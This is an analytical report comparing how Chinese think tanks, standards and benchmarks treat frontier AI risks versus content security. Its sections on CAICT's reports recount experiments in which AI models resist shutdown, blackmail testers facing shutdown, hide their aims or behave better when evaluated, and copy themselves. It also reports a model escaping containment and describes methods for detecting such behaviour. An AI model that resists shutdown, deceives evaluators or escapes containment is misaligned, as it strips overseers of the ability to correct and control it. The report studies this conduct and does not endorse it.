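# Chinese-language writing on AI safety: how much concerns frontier risks and how much concerns content security

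## What counts as Chinese-language AI safety writing, and how to sort it

Chinese-language writing on AI safety consists of journal articles, think-tank reports, test results, standards, company papers and blog posts about what can go wrong with AI and what to do about it. It is written in China, mostly for readers there, and much of it has no English version. Foreign readers usually want to know how seriously Chinese experts and officials take frontier risks, meaning severe harm from the most capable general AI models. Such harm could come from severe misuse, when people use a model for large cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or from loss of control, when AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer supervise or stop them effectively.

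The balance between frontier risks and content security in Chinese-language AI safety writing depends a good deal on which documents one reads. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, drew on research papers, scientists' public statements and party policy texts, and found growing evidence that China shares the worry about extreme risks. Eleven months later Alex Colville, in China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), warned against seeing convergence where there was little. Colville relied mainly on a different kind of document, a technical standard that puts political content at the top of its list of risks.

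### Who issues what, and whom it binds

| Kind of document | Usual issuer | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Journal article | University and institute researchers | Nobody |
| Think-tank report, often titled "white paper" or "blue book" | State research institutes | Nobody, though its authors may sit close to regulators |
| Alliance test report | An industry alliance and the institute that runs it | Nobody; companies choose to take part |
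| Standards document | National standards committees | Formally nobody in most cases; in practice, companies that need approval to launch |
| Company white paper | AI developers, telecoms and security firms | At most the company itself |
| Blog post | Companies, institutes, individual researchers | Nobody |

Binding regulations are a separate category from all of these. Their main issuer is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the lead regulator of online content and AI services, often jointly with several ministries. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a late-2024 survey of Chinese bodies whose work resembles that of the US and British AI safety institutes, describes the CAC as China's primary online censorship office. Companies need its review before offering generative AI products to the public.

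TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, also writes AI safety standards and frameworks. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, place it under the CAC. In 2026 it set up a dedicated AI Safety Working Group, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. Its documents differ in authority. The AI Safety Governance Framework, issued in 2024 and revised in 2025, is guidance without legal force. A "technical document", such as TC260's 2024 requirements for generative AI, also ranks low. Jia Kai of Shanghai Jiao Tong University notes in *厘清算法安全（影响）评估制度逻辑，加快提升人工智能治理水平* (roughly "Clarifying the logic of algorithm safety assessment") that these requirements are not mandatory and that their effect depends on how regulators, developers and outside assessors use them. National standards carry more authority, but those with the prefix GB/T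 are only recommended, so a company may in principle ignore them. A company that wants to launch a chatbot in China has less freedom to ignore the standard, because regulators use it to judge the application.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). It publishes long reports, such as *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), an "AI risk governance report" that gives companies a working procedure for identifying, assessing and responding to risks. These reports are not binding, but the people who write them are close to those who write the rules. In *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, the translation newsletter ChinAI lists the affiliations of one report's four authors as CAICT, the industry alliance, MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security.

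That alliance is the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China (AIIA), an industry body through which CAICT runs model tests and company pledges. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) reports that in the 2026 round, companies register their models, CAICT evaluates them in June and July, then issues certificates and publicises the results. Taking part is a commercial decision. A good score helps to sell a model, so a company has reason to enter tests that it expects to pass.

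The obvious place to look for journal articles is CNKI, the main commercial database of Chinese academic journals, but searching it by keyword raises the first problems with vocabulary.

### One word for "safety" and "security"

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) can mean "safety" or "security". DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) points out that it is part of the words for national security (国家安全) and cybersecurity (网络安全). It is also part of 人工智能安全, which can mean "AI safety" or "AI security".

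A national standard of April 2025 has one Chinese title and two English ones. The official English title, printed on the cover, is *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) and one other agency. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University translated the same text as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. An English reader would expect the first title to cover hackers and stolen data, and the second to cover accidents and dangerous models. In a note, CSET's translators justify "safety" by saying that the drafters mostly discuss accidents and unforeseen problems, and only secondarily deliberate abuse or sabotage. That is reasonable, but a reader couldn't guess from either title that most of the listed risks concern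 what a chatbot might say.

CSET also made the opposite choice when it translated the *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)* (2019) by CESI, another think tank under MIIT. The translator judged "security" the better fit and used it by default in doubtful cases. Other outlets mix the two terms without comment. Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 opens consultation on draft "Artificial Intelligence Safety Standard System (V1.0)"* (2025) uses "Safety" in its heading and "Security" in its text for the same draft system. The European standards project SESEC (2025) wrote of TC260's "AI Security Governance Framework", although it also reprinted the official English text, which is titled *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2025). That text itself uses "security" in its first principle, a vision of "common, comprehensive, cooperative, and sustainable security".

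Those four adjectives come from Chinese foreign policy and show how broadly *anquan* is used. Liu and Xu (2025), two scholars at a school of Marxism, organise their journal article *推进全球人工智能安全治理的中国方案及战略实践* ("China's approach to advancing global AI *anquan* governance") around common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable security. Its first keyword is 人工智能安全 ("AI safety"), so a search for that term in Chinese journals returns this piece on diplomacy and world peace alongside papers on jailbreaks.

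Sheehan writes "safety/security" wherever the context leaves the meaning of *anquan* open. This matters especially for official slogans. Party leaders have long called for AI that is *anquan*, reliable and controllable, and Sheehan reads the context of that phrase as national security and sovereign control over the technology. Translating *anquan* as "safe" there would give a different impression.

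### Content security and its legal basis

Content security (内容安全) means keeping a model's outputs within Chinese law and political and social rules. It predates chatbots, as China's earlier rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes already called for *anquan* evaluations. According to Sheehan, the purpose was to stop the spread of content that was politically sensitive or infringed citizens' economic and social rights. For generative AI, the legal source is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the CAC and six other Chinese government bodies issued in July 2023 and put into effect that August.

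Article 4 requires providers and users to uphold the "core socialist values", the party's official list of national, social and personal virtues. It bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image, undermines national unity or promotes terrorism, along with obscenity and false information. It also covers discrimination, trade secrets, privacy and other people's rights. Article 9 makes the provider legally responsible, as the producer, for whatever its model generates. Under Article 14, a provider that finds illegal content must stop and remove it, correct the model by further training and report to the authorities. Article 17 requires any service that can shape public opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator. According to SESEC, TC260's 2024 requirements set the criteria for that assessment, and the April 2025 standard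 is their more authoritative successor.

The standard lists 31 risks in training data and outputs. Eight fall under violations of core socialist values, nine under discrimination, five under commercial offences, seven under violations of other people's rights, such as privacy and reputation, and two under inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive fields like medicine. None of them concerns loss of control or names biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Some of the list would be familiar to a compliance officer in any country, though the political items would not. Colville found that a set of sample test questions, which one of the bodies behind the standard helped write, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

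The Interim Measures do not cover a powerful model that a laboratory runs only internally, which is one setting where loss of control, a frontier risk, could begin. Article 2 limits the measures to services for the public in mainland China and exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public.

### Loss of control: a term without a settled meaning

The Chinese term for loss of control, *shikong* (失控), is an everyday word for anything that has got out of hand. Its technical sense in AI is recent and still loose. In February 2025 the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, compared vocabularies for AI risks at a dialogue in Munich. CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) records that they put forward 20 terms and that each side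 defined nine of them. The second part, by Li Qiang, a specialist in military law at China University of Political Science and Law, followed in December and deals with loss of control.

Li's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (CISS, 2025) opens by stating that Chinese literature contains no definition of "loss of control" in the context of AI. Chinese writers had already shown interest in the subject, however. Gao Wen, director of a large state laboratory, co-wrote a paper in 2021 on the dangers of artificial general intelligence, and a 2023 CAICT paper discussed humans losing control over AI systems. The term's meaning is also unsettled in English, and Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) are still trying to establish it in *Reframing AI loss of control*.

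Li bases a definition of loss of control on the ordinary meaning of "control", which is keeping something within bounds. This requires assessing it accurately and correcting its course, and loss of control is whatever falls short of that. Li identifies two dimensions, one in which the thing stops behaving according to set rules or human wishes, and another in which people lose the ability to operate and manage it. For AI, Li's definition is met if either the system does not operate toward the goals people intended or people cannot effectively supervise it and intervene.

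The "or" makes the definition very wide. A delivery robot that takes a wrong turn meets the first condition, even if a bystander can switch it off. Most English-language concern about loss of control is about systems that meet both conditions, because people can repair a malfunctioning system if they can stop it.

The examples under Li's definition are broader still. One, from a 2025 white paper on AI agents, is "behavioural" loss of control, in which an agent departs from its preset course because of a badly matched objective, failed resource management or gradual drift, with unpredictable physical results. Another, from the second version of TC260's framework, is headed loss of control over knowledge and capabilities for nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. In this case the AI system does what its user asks, and the danger is that a terrorist obtains the knowledge. English-language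 discussion would call that misuse. The suggested countermeasures are equally mixed. They include "guardrails" that filter a model's inputs and outputs to keep generated content compliant, which is a standard content-security measure.

Li also borrows two tests from international law that courts use to decide whether a state is responsible for an armed group's actions. A state has "overall control" if it funds, trains or equips the group and helps to organise or plan its operations. "Effective control" is stricter and requires proof that the state ordered the particular act. Li proposes replacing "armed group" with "AI system". A company might then have overall control of an agent that it trained and deployed, but not effective control of a purchase the agent made without instructions. This distinction is more precise than the definition, though Li does not develop it.

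Counting 失控 to measure Chinese concern about loss of control therefore produces errors in both directions. The count includes passages about weapons knowledge and malfunctioning agents, as well as everyday uses of the word, and it misses some passages that belong. The framework's most direct description of AI escaping human control, in which a system acquires resources, copies itself and seeks power, does not contain 失控 in the Chinese wording that Li quotes. It uses 脱离人类控制, "breaking away from human control", instead. A search for 失控 would still find the framework, since the word occurs elsewhere in it, but a count of passages would include the one about terrorists and miss the one about AI escaping human control.

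### Where "only in Chinese" begins and ends

Some Chinese AI safety documents are published in both Chinese and English, so language alone does not settle what counts. TC260 released both versions of its framework with official English translations, and the AI companies that signed a safety pledge in December 2024 published it in both languages. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* is also bilingual. Such documents count as Chinese-language writing if their main readers are Chinese. Sheehan and Singer judge that this is true of the second version of TC260's framework, because it came out during a domestic cybersecurity week and steers domestic standards. The International AI Safety Report's *国际人工智能安全报告* (2025) does not count, because it is a translation of an international report chaired by the Canadian scientist Yoshua Bengio. It shows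 what is available to Chinese readers rather than the views of Chinese authors. Conversely, the China AI Safety and Development Association, China's answer to the foreign AI safety institutes, had a website only in English when DigiChina examined the association in February 2025.

The status can also change over time. SAMR and its partner agency issued the April 2025 standard on the 25th, TC260 posted the text on 30 June, and it took effect on 1 November. CSET's full English translation, SAMR's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), is dated 28 May 2026, nearly seven months after the standard took effect.

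The largest complication is that many Chinese researchers write their technical work in English. FLAMES, a benchmark from the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab, tests whether models respect human values when they answer in Chinese, but it was published in English. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, compiled a dataset of Chinese papers and preprints on frontier safety for its spring 2024 survey. It noticed more evaluation of power-seeking and of chemical or biological misuse, whereas earlier tests had focused on toxicity, bias and content security. Papers in English do not count as Chinese-language writing, so a low share of frontier topics in Chinese journals may reflect where researchers publish as much as what they work on.

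### Five classes of risk, four levels of depth

Neither *anquan* nor 失控 reliably identifies a text's subject, so texts have to be sorted by the harm they describe. Nearly all of them fall into five classes.

| Class | What belongs in it |
|---|---|
| Content security | Outputs that break Chinese law or political and social rules |
| Data and system security | Leaks, poisoned training data, backdoors, attacks on the model or its software |
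| Reliability and social effects | Errors, unfair decisions, job losses, dependence on chatbots, ordinary fraud |
| Severe misuse | People using AI for large cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Loss of control | Systems acting against human intentions while people cannot supervise or stop them effectively |

Frontier risk consists of severe misuse and loss of control. Data and system security, reliability, and social effects make up the large remainder that is neither frontier risk nor content security. Some topics can fit more than one category, depending on how a text treats them. For example, discrimination counts as content security where a text treats it as a forbidden kind of output, and as a social effect where the concern is that a model unfairly rejects job applicants.

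A second scale grades how thoroughly a text treats a risk. At the lowest level, mention, the text only names the risk. At the next, discussion, it explains how the harm would come about or why it matters. The third level, own evidence, requires original tests or data. The highest level is a concrete measure or requirement, specific enough that an outsider could check whether anyone had carried it out. Each document gets a separate grade in each class, based on the deepest treatment it contains, so a standard can reach the top level on content security without mentioning loss of control.

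A document's depth does not depend on its legal force. A company blog may describe an exact procedure that nobody has to follow. The AI clause added to China's revised Cybersecurity Law created no new legal requirements, according to AI Safety in China.

At the top level of classification, the April 2025 standard's rules for model outputs are content security. The standard requires providers to ensure that at least 90% of a model's outputs pass, and a note defines a pass as a sampled output free of all 31 listed risks. The test, described in an appendix, uses at least 1,000 questions drawn at random for human graders and at least 1,000 for automatic checks.

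In the introduction to *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* ("Misuse of AI by non-state actors and its impact on international security"), Lu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) write that misuse of frontier AI by terrorists or transnational criminal groups would gravely endanger peace and security. That sentence alone would count as a mention of severe misuse, but the collection counts as discussion because its six essays examine the routes to misuse and possible countermeasures.

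The last sentence is harder to place. One of the measures against loss of control that Li takes from TC260's second framework is that developers regularly test whether a model might pose such a risk. This names an actor and an action but doesn't specify a test, a threshold or anyone to check the result, so it fits better under discussion than under requirement. The glossary's English version says that developers "will be required" to run the tests, but the Chinese has no word for "required", so someone reading only the English could easily grade the sentence too high.

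## Research reports by CAICT and other state think tanks

CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, issued two reports on AI safety in quick succession. The first, a 58-page safety research report, came out on 24 November 2025, and the newsletter AI Safety in China summarised it in English. The second, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) ("AI safety governance research report"), came out in January 2026 and has 44 numbered pages. They are easy to confuse because their titles are almost the same and the January report has 2025 on its cover. The November report ranks AI risks by priority and puts loss of control well down the list. The January report offers companies a practical framework and has more on loss of control than that ranking would suggest.

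### Frontier risks in the November 2025 report

CAICT's November report uses "frontier risks" for dangers that arise in the model itself. According to AI Safety in China, these are "alignment resistance" and the development of self-awareness. "Alignment resistance" suggests a model that works against attempts to make its behaviour fit intended goals, which belongs under loss of control.

Self-awareness is a stranger choice. CAICT's example, AI agents conversing in a non-human language, isn't much evidence of it, because machines have exchanged data in codes people can't follow since the first modems. The example does raise a supervision problem, because people can't check messages they can't read. But a system could escape control without any awareness, and awareness might not make it disobey.

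The report does not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. AI Safety in China calls this surprising, since CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had publicly stressed the importance of such risks. Three days after CAICT released the report, the central government published an arms control white paper that described the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals as increasingly prominent.

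The report does address severe misuse. CAICT warns that coding models could make autonomous, wide-scale cyberattacks possible, and it tested 15 open-source models for weaknesses that could allow them. Cyberattacks therefore rate "own evidence" on the four-level scale, higher than anything in the report on loss of control.

CAICT also produced its own evidence on content security. It worked with Ant Group, a financial technology company, to test DeepSeek's R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. In the test, which ChinAI highlighted, about 6% of the reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories, and CAICT called this a new type of content security risk. Safety researchers elsewhere read such reasoning for signs that a model is deceiving its users. CAICT also sees it as a place where forbidden content can appear, even if the final answer contains none.

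The report also says that researchers at Peking University found that a short phrase about the distance between two paths in a tree sent R1 into reasoning that never ended. Random garbled characters could do the same. The harm is wasted computing power and a service that hangs, so it belongs with data and system security rather than loss of control, although a Chinese reader might well call it 失控 ("out of control") in the everyday sense.

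### How CAICT ranks the risks

CAICT prioritizes risks by how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology is. More mature technology raises a risk's priority. AI Safety in China reports four grades, with these examples.

| Priority | Example | Severity | Likelihood | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Harms already visible in current systems (none named) | High | High | Not stated |
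| Medium | Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries | Relatively low | High | High |
| Medium-low | Self-awareness and loss of control in AGI | Very high | Low in the near term | Low |
| Low | Applications still at the proof-of-concept stage, or threats of limited reach | Limited | Not stated | Low |

Loss of control over artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people across most kinds of mental work, has the highest severity rating in the table. CAICT lowers the overall risk rating to "medium-low" because it judges that loss of control is unlikely in the near term and that the technology is immature. That is one grade below the rating for a chatbot leaking customer data. CAICT adds that the risk still calls for long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

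The rule as reported has no weights, but made-up scores can show how much the ranking depends on each judgement. If low counts as 1, medium as 2, high as 3 and very high as 4, and the three variables are added up, data leaks score 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 and loss of control scores 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, which matches CAICT's order. If the likelihood of loss of control is medium rather than low, the two tie. If the technology is also further along than CAICT thought, loss of control moves ahead with 8. Counting severity twice, with CAICT's judgements unchanged, also puts loss of control first, by 10 to 8.

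Multiplying the scores at first makes the ranking more robust, with leaks at 9 and loss of control at 4. But raising both likelihood and maturity to medium brings loss of control to 16. A scale from 1 to 4 also understates how much the two harms could differ in size. Suppose that losing control of a very capable system did a million times the damage of one data leak. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing control would then carry a thousand times the expected damage of a certain leak.

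Likelihood and maturity also overlap. AGI is unlikely to cause harm soon largely because nobody has built it, so the rule counts much the same fact twice.

CAICT can reasonably argue that it was ranking governance measures rather than the dangers themselves. An inspector can check a chatbot for leaks today, whereas a test for a system that doesn't exist yet may measure the wrong thing. But if good tests and shutdown procedures take years to develop, work on them has to start while the likelihood still looks low, and setting priorities by near-term likelihood will tend to delay it.

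CAICT's own January report casts some doubt on the likelihood judgement. On page 17, it gives the use of AI for biological or chemical weapons as an example of an event whose probability is hard to calculate, and the ranking rule depends on such probabilities.

Other experts have put the chances of catastrophe far above "low". Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) describes a survey in which researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 international experts about 24 risks between 2025 and 2030. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes. They put the chance of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities, or causing mass harm that could kill millions, at one in five. These estimates are opinions, and they bear more directly on the weapons risks that the November report left out than on its grade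 for loss of control.

Axios also mentions that in July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its containment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This event fits CAICT's categories badly, since people can take it seriously without believing in AGI or machine self-awareness. With the same made-up scores, such an escape might rate medium in severity and high in likelihood and maturity, for a total of 8, above data leaks. CAICT ranks loss of control so low partly because it ties that risk to AGI.

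### Sorting the January 2026 report page by page

The January report is a good test for the five classes of risk because it covers AI safety broadly. The table below, compiled for this reference report, classifies the January report's 44 numbered pages, excluding the preface and contents. Each page counts toward the class that fills most of its lines, or toward "no single class" if it surveys policy, describes general management or mixes several risks evenly. Labels and watermarks for AI-generated material count as content security. The last column gives the January report's deepest treatment of each class.

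| Class | Pages it dominates | Deepest treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Content security | 3 (pp. 19, 25, 42) | Concrete measure: complete the safety assessment and filing before launch, and label outputs (p. 24) |
| Data and system security | 7 (pp. 11, 14, 28–30, 39, 41) | Concrete measure: disable redundant services and close unused ports (p. 28) |
| Reliability and social effects | 6 (pp. 12, 15, 26, 37, 38, 40) | Concrete measure: check a model's decisions against a library of safety rules (p. 40) |
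| Severe misuse | 0 | Mention (pp. 17, 22, 27) |
| Loss of control | 3 (pp. 13, 27, 44) | Discussion (p. 13) |
| No single class | 25 | |

Some pages are hard to classify. Page 25 is about cleaning training data, which sounds like data security. But one of its examples is a method from Tsinghua University, Nanyang Technological University and Ant Group that removes violent, discriminatory and sensitive material, and the harm in that case is forbidden output. Another reader might classify that page differently, and perhaps three or four others, but most of the report would still concern neither frontier risks nor content security.

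The report devotes as many pages to loss of control as to content security, which few readers of English-language commentary would expect from a Chinese state think tank. But it only discusses loss of control in general terms, while its content security guidance specifies what a company must do before launch, clearly enough that an outsider could check whether the company had done it.

Counting every page with any passage on frontier risk raises the figure to 18 of 44. Twelve of those pages contain only a mention or the end of a passage. Page 2, for example, lists "technology out of control" alongside misjudgement and failed value alignment. Pages 5 and 6 record two statements on catastrophic risks and red lines for AI behaviour by international scientists, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. Page 7 lists new state laws on frontier models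 in California and New York. The six pages with real discussion are 10, 12, 13, 22, 27 and 44.

### The experiments on page 13

CAICT argues, starting on page 12, that emergent abilities easily make a model's behaviour uncontrollable. Models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters (the internal values that training adjusts) show abilities that smaller models lack, such as complex logical reasoning. Because nobody fully understands why, developers can't predict from theory which abilities will appear or set precise limits through training.

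Page 13 supports this with experiments on existing models:

| Behaviour | Finding as CAICT gives it | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing shutdown | OpenAI's o3 refused in 7 of 100 tests; o4-mini and Codex-mini also resisted | Palisade Research, United States |
| Blackmail | Claude Opus 4 tried to coerce testers in 84% of runs when it faced shutdown | Safety test of an American model by its developer, Anthropic |
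| Concealment during tests | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 tended to hide their aims and evade evaluation in some extreme scenarios | American models |
| Behaving better when tested | Reasoning models with 32 to 671 billion parameters, and agents with memory, acted more safely under test than in real settings | A paper titled *Evaluation Faking*; CAICT names no institution |

The last experiment probably included a Chinese model, since 671 billion parameters is the size of DeepSeek's R1. CAICT names only American models.

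CAICT writes that OpenAI's models circumvented or sabotaged the shutdown script in a large number of tests, even after an explicit instruction to allow shutdown, but the only figure it gives is seven in a hundred. The 84% blackmail rate comes from a scenario in which Anthropic's model was about to be shut down, so it reflects the model's behavior under that pressure, not how often it blackmails anyone in ordinary use. CAICT took the 84% figure from a news site for university technology staff rather than from Anthropic's report.

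The passage ends with superintelligence, which CAICT describes as moving from theoretical discussion into early practice. CAICT cites a statement that scientists launched in October 2025 as a warning that a breakthrough brings great risks. It doesn't mention that the signatories wanted to prohibit the development of superintelligence until it could be done safely.

CAICT's own test data in this part of the report are about hallucination, in which a model states falsehoods as fact. Its AI institute found that language models hallucinate in more than 10% of outputs, and that models that also handle images or sound do so in more than 30%. These figures are on page 12, a few lines before the argument about loss of control, which relies on work done elsewhere.

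### What companies are supposed to do

Most of the report describes a framework that CAICT calls "two horizontals and three verticals" (两横三纵). The horizontals are management and technology, and the verticals are the stages at which a company applies them: developing a model, deploying it in a system and running it in an application. Some of its advice is detailed, such as scanning software containers for flaws, restricting what an agent may do without a person's approval, and comparing a model's factual answers with reliable sources.

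This framework includes frontier risk, but illustrates it with a US company's practice, whereas its example of setting red lines is Chinese. On page 22 CAICT advises companies to set red lines for a model's purpose and cites Alibaba, which has compliance points for personal information, content security, model security and intellectual property. It then advises them to set criteria for how much frontier risk they will accept and cites OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, with its categories for cyberattacks, weapons, persuasion and autonomy. CAICT proposes no criterion of its own. It also attributes these categories and their risk grades to the second version of OpenAI's framework, but they come from the first, and OpenAI had dropped persuasion by the second.

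The same division appears in the survey of testing on pages 9 and 10. CAICT cites its own industry alliance's benchmark as its example of testing for content security. For dangerous capabilities, it cites the American evaluator METR and the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded. According to AI Safety in China, CAICT makes a similar observation in the November report, that foreign evaluations emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions while Chinese ones concentrate on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values.

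Page 27 comes closest to a measure against loss of control. It deals with models that comply on the surface and break the rules in substance, and it describes three ways to catch them:

- Testers can mislead a model about whether it is in training, under evaluation or in real use, so that it can't adjust its behaviour to the occasion. CAICT credits this to Anthropic, Redwood Research, New York University and the Canadian institute Mila.
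- They can disguise a test as a routine task to bring out hidden abilities, especially in chemistry and biology, as Apollo Research proposed.
- They can monitor a model's reasoning as well as its answers, an approach that CAICT takes from OpenAI and LASR Labs.

These are real techniques, and a Chinese developer who read the page would know where to look next. But CAICT sets no threshold and doesn't say how often to test or who should check the results. An outsider couldn't tell whether a company had followed the advice, so the page counts as discussion.

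All this foreign material is partly a sign of wide reading. ChinAI, reviewing a slide version of the report, was struck by how closely it follows developments abroad. But some of the reading was quick. Two links in the footnotes on page 35 end in a tag that ChatGPT adds to web addresses. The slides also include a good anecdote that is weak evidence of machine deception, a February 2025 chess game in which DeepSeek persuaded ChatGPT that the rules had changed and won with illegal moves.

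The chapter on particular industries covers finance, medicine, transport, energy and telecoms, and has no passage on frontier risks. It describes problems such as a bank's customer-service bot giving an improper answer or a model sending a wrong instruction to a coal mine. Postal Savings Bank combines a sensitive-word filter with a small model that checks both questions and answers. The preface helps explain this focus, because in it CAICT thanks that bank, two telecoms operators, a coal research institute, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu for their support. These organisations would naturally want help with systems they already run.

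The outlook on the last three pages sets short- and medium-term priorities, starting with the origin and authenticity of content. CAICT expects fake news and mass-produced malicious material to become more serious as generative AI spreads. It recommends invisible watermarks that survive tampering, so that investigators can trace who created a piece of content, which model generated it and how it spread. The next priorities are explainable decisions, better company management and safety tests for each industry.

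CAICT places loss of control only in the distant future. It writes that AI may one day surpass human intelligence or even become self-aware, and that it is very uncertain whether its behaviour would stay consistent with humanity's core interests. In response, CAICT suggests research on "safety by design", new institutions and international cooperation. Thirty pages earlier, the report describes current models that resist shutdown and behave better when tested. CAICT may regard this behaviour, seen in the laboratory, as a symptom of a danger that is still remote, which would be a coherent view. But the report does not identify any intermediate step, such as a sign in today's models that should prompt companies to act sooner.

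### Whether attention to loss of control has grown

CAICT was writing about loss of control in 2023, before either of the new reports, and the January report lists a 2022 safety framework and two 2024 reports among its foundations. Much of the evidence on page 13 dates from 2025, including Palisade's shutdown tests, the Claude results and *Evaluation Faking*.

CAICT's January report, however, describes on its first page a worldwide shift from concern with macro-level risks to the safety problems that arise as industry develops. It later mentions that Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and that the 2025 Paris summit replaced "safety" with "action" in its title. CAICT presents these changes as a move towards practical work. Its own testing had moved in a similar direction. The first benchmark, in April 2024, included questions on a model's appetite for power,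 while an update a year later reported only on hallucination.

CAICT's *人工智能产业发展研究报告* (2026) ("AI industry development research report"), a companion report from the same month, gives frontier risks more prominence. It is mostly about models, chips and markets, but its ten-page safety chapter opens by dividing AI risks into "real" and "frontier" ones and treats the two at similar length. The real risks include leaked system prompts and lawyers who cited court cases that ChatGPT had invented. The frontier risks include the shutdown and blackmail experiments, as well as a test of 32 Chinese and foreign models by a team at Fudan University in Shanghai, which found that 11 could copy themselves. The governance report leaves out the Fudan result, although it comes from a Chinese experiment on a central part of loss of control.

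The industry report ends with a call to maintain physical safety and prevent loss-of-control behaviour (失控行为), but it doesn't explain how. The chapter's section on misuse covers deepfakes, fraud and watermarks but not weapons.

Another MIIT think tank, the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), listed loss of control as a type of ethical risk several months before CAICT's November report. CCID's April 2025 slides, *人工智能伦理风险与治理研究* ("Research on AI ethics risks and governance"), list five types: infringement of rights, discrimination, harm to society, unclear responsibility and loss of control. The slides define loss of control as AI behaviour and effects that exceed what people anticipated, understand and can control.

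Half of that category is the weakening of human agency, which CCID traces to "cognitive offloading" and "algorithm superstition", meaning that people hand their thinking to software and trust it too much. Under the five classes used here, that is a social effect. The other half is loss of control over AI, which CCID blames on the unpredictability of systems that learn by themselves and on ethics reviews that have become a formality. Because CCID explains how loss of control could arise, its coverage of that risk reaches the level of discussion.

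CCID proposes a comprehensive AI law, stronger enforcement, more international cooperation and incentives for ethical conduct, but no measure specific to loss of control. It had also asked more than ten companies, including Huawei, Tencent and JD.com, what they wanted from regulators. They asked for supervision that distinguishes between uses, better coordination between rules, and clearer definitions of terms such as "public opinion attributes and social mobilisation capability", which triggers the security assessment under the Interim Measures.

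## The industry alliance's model tests and company pledges

CAICT took its evidence on loss of control from foreign laboratories and gave the risk a medium-low priority. Much of its own evidence comes from the AI Safety Benchmark, a set of model tests it runs with the industry alliance, AIIA. Many of China's leading AI developers have also signed voluntary safety pledges through the alliance. Both the tests and the pledges now mention frontier safety, but the results CAICT had published by spring 2026 mostly concerned false statements, forbidden content and unsafe code.

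### How the AI Safety Benchmark works

CAICT launched the benchmark in April 2024 with more than 30 other organisations. Evaluators give a model prompts and judge its answers. Many of the prompts are attacks, worded to trick the model into answering when it should refuse. According to CAICT's January report, the benchmark has over a million test items and uses more than 20 methods of attack.

The original tests have three dimensions, which CAICT divides into more than 30 types of risk. The first, "bottom lines and red lines" (底线红线), covers the legal and political limits on what a model may say, so it is content security. The second is data security. The third, social ethics, fits mostly under reliability and social effects, although a test for sexist answers could also count as content security. AI Safety in China gives a different list of original dimensions: content safety, adversarial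 safety and application safety. Adversarial safety is defined by the tester's method rather than the type of harm, so a disguised question about a banned political topic could fit under both content safety and adversarial safety.

ChinAI's *Abandoned?*, a mid-2025 check on three Chinese safety benchmarks, translates two notable items from 2024 as "Appeal for power" and "Inclination for anti-humanity". *Chinese AISI Counterparts* translates the first as "appeals for rights". The Chinese words for power (权力) and rights (权利) are both pronounced *quanli* and differ by one character. The translation matters because power-seeking is a standard worry about loss of control, whereas a model that asked for rights would mainly raise questions about its moral status.

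*Chinese AISI Counterparts* suggests that the two items might reflect concern about loss of control. A CAICT report of July 2024 gives that reading some support. It describes Fangsheng, the evaluation platform that includes the benchmark, and prominently cites Geoffrey Hinton's fear of AI "taking over". But the items only test what a model writes. A chatbot might write that it wants power because its training data contain many stories about robots that want power. A model that was working against its users could also pass by giving a modest answer.

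CAICT was publishing results from its benchmark every quarter, while ChinAI found that two other benchmarks had lapsed. SuperCLUE-Safety, from a Chinese benchmarking group, was last updated in January 2024, and FLAMES, the Shanghai AI Lab's test of human values, in December 2023. For the last quarter of 2024, CAICT tested seven language models and nine multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, against several kinds of attack.

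### The frontier dimension of version 2.0

AI Safety in China gives 10 February 2026 as the release date of version 2.0, but CAICT's January report already shows the new framework and dates it to 2025. The five dimensions are content, protection, application, scenarios and frontier. "Scenarios" means particular industries, such as energy, finance and transport. The frontier dimension covers self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous domains.

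CAICT's testing framework now includes both kinds of frontier risk, a change from the November 2025 report, which left weapons out.

The tests' names don't show how demanding they are. To test for deception, an evaluator could ask a model whether it would ever lie, but this would have the same weakness as the 2024 items on power and anti-humanity. A better test would give the model a task in which lying helps it succeed and then check what it does.

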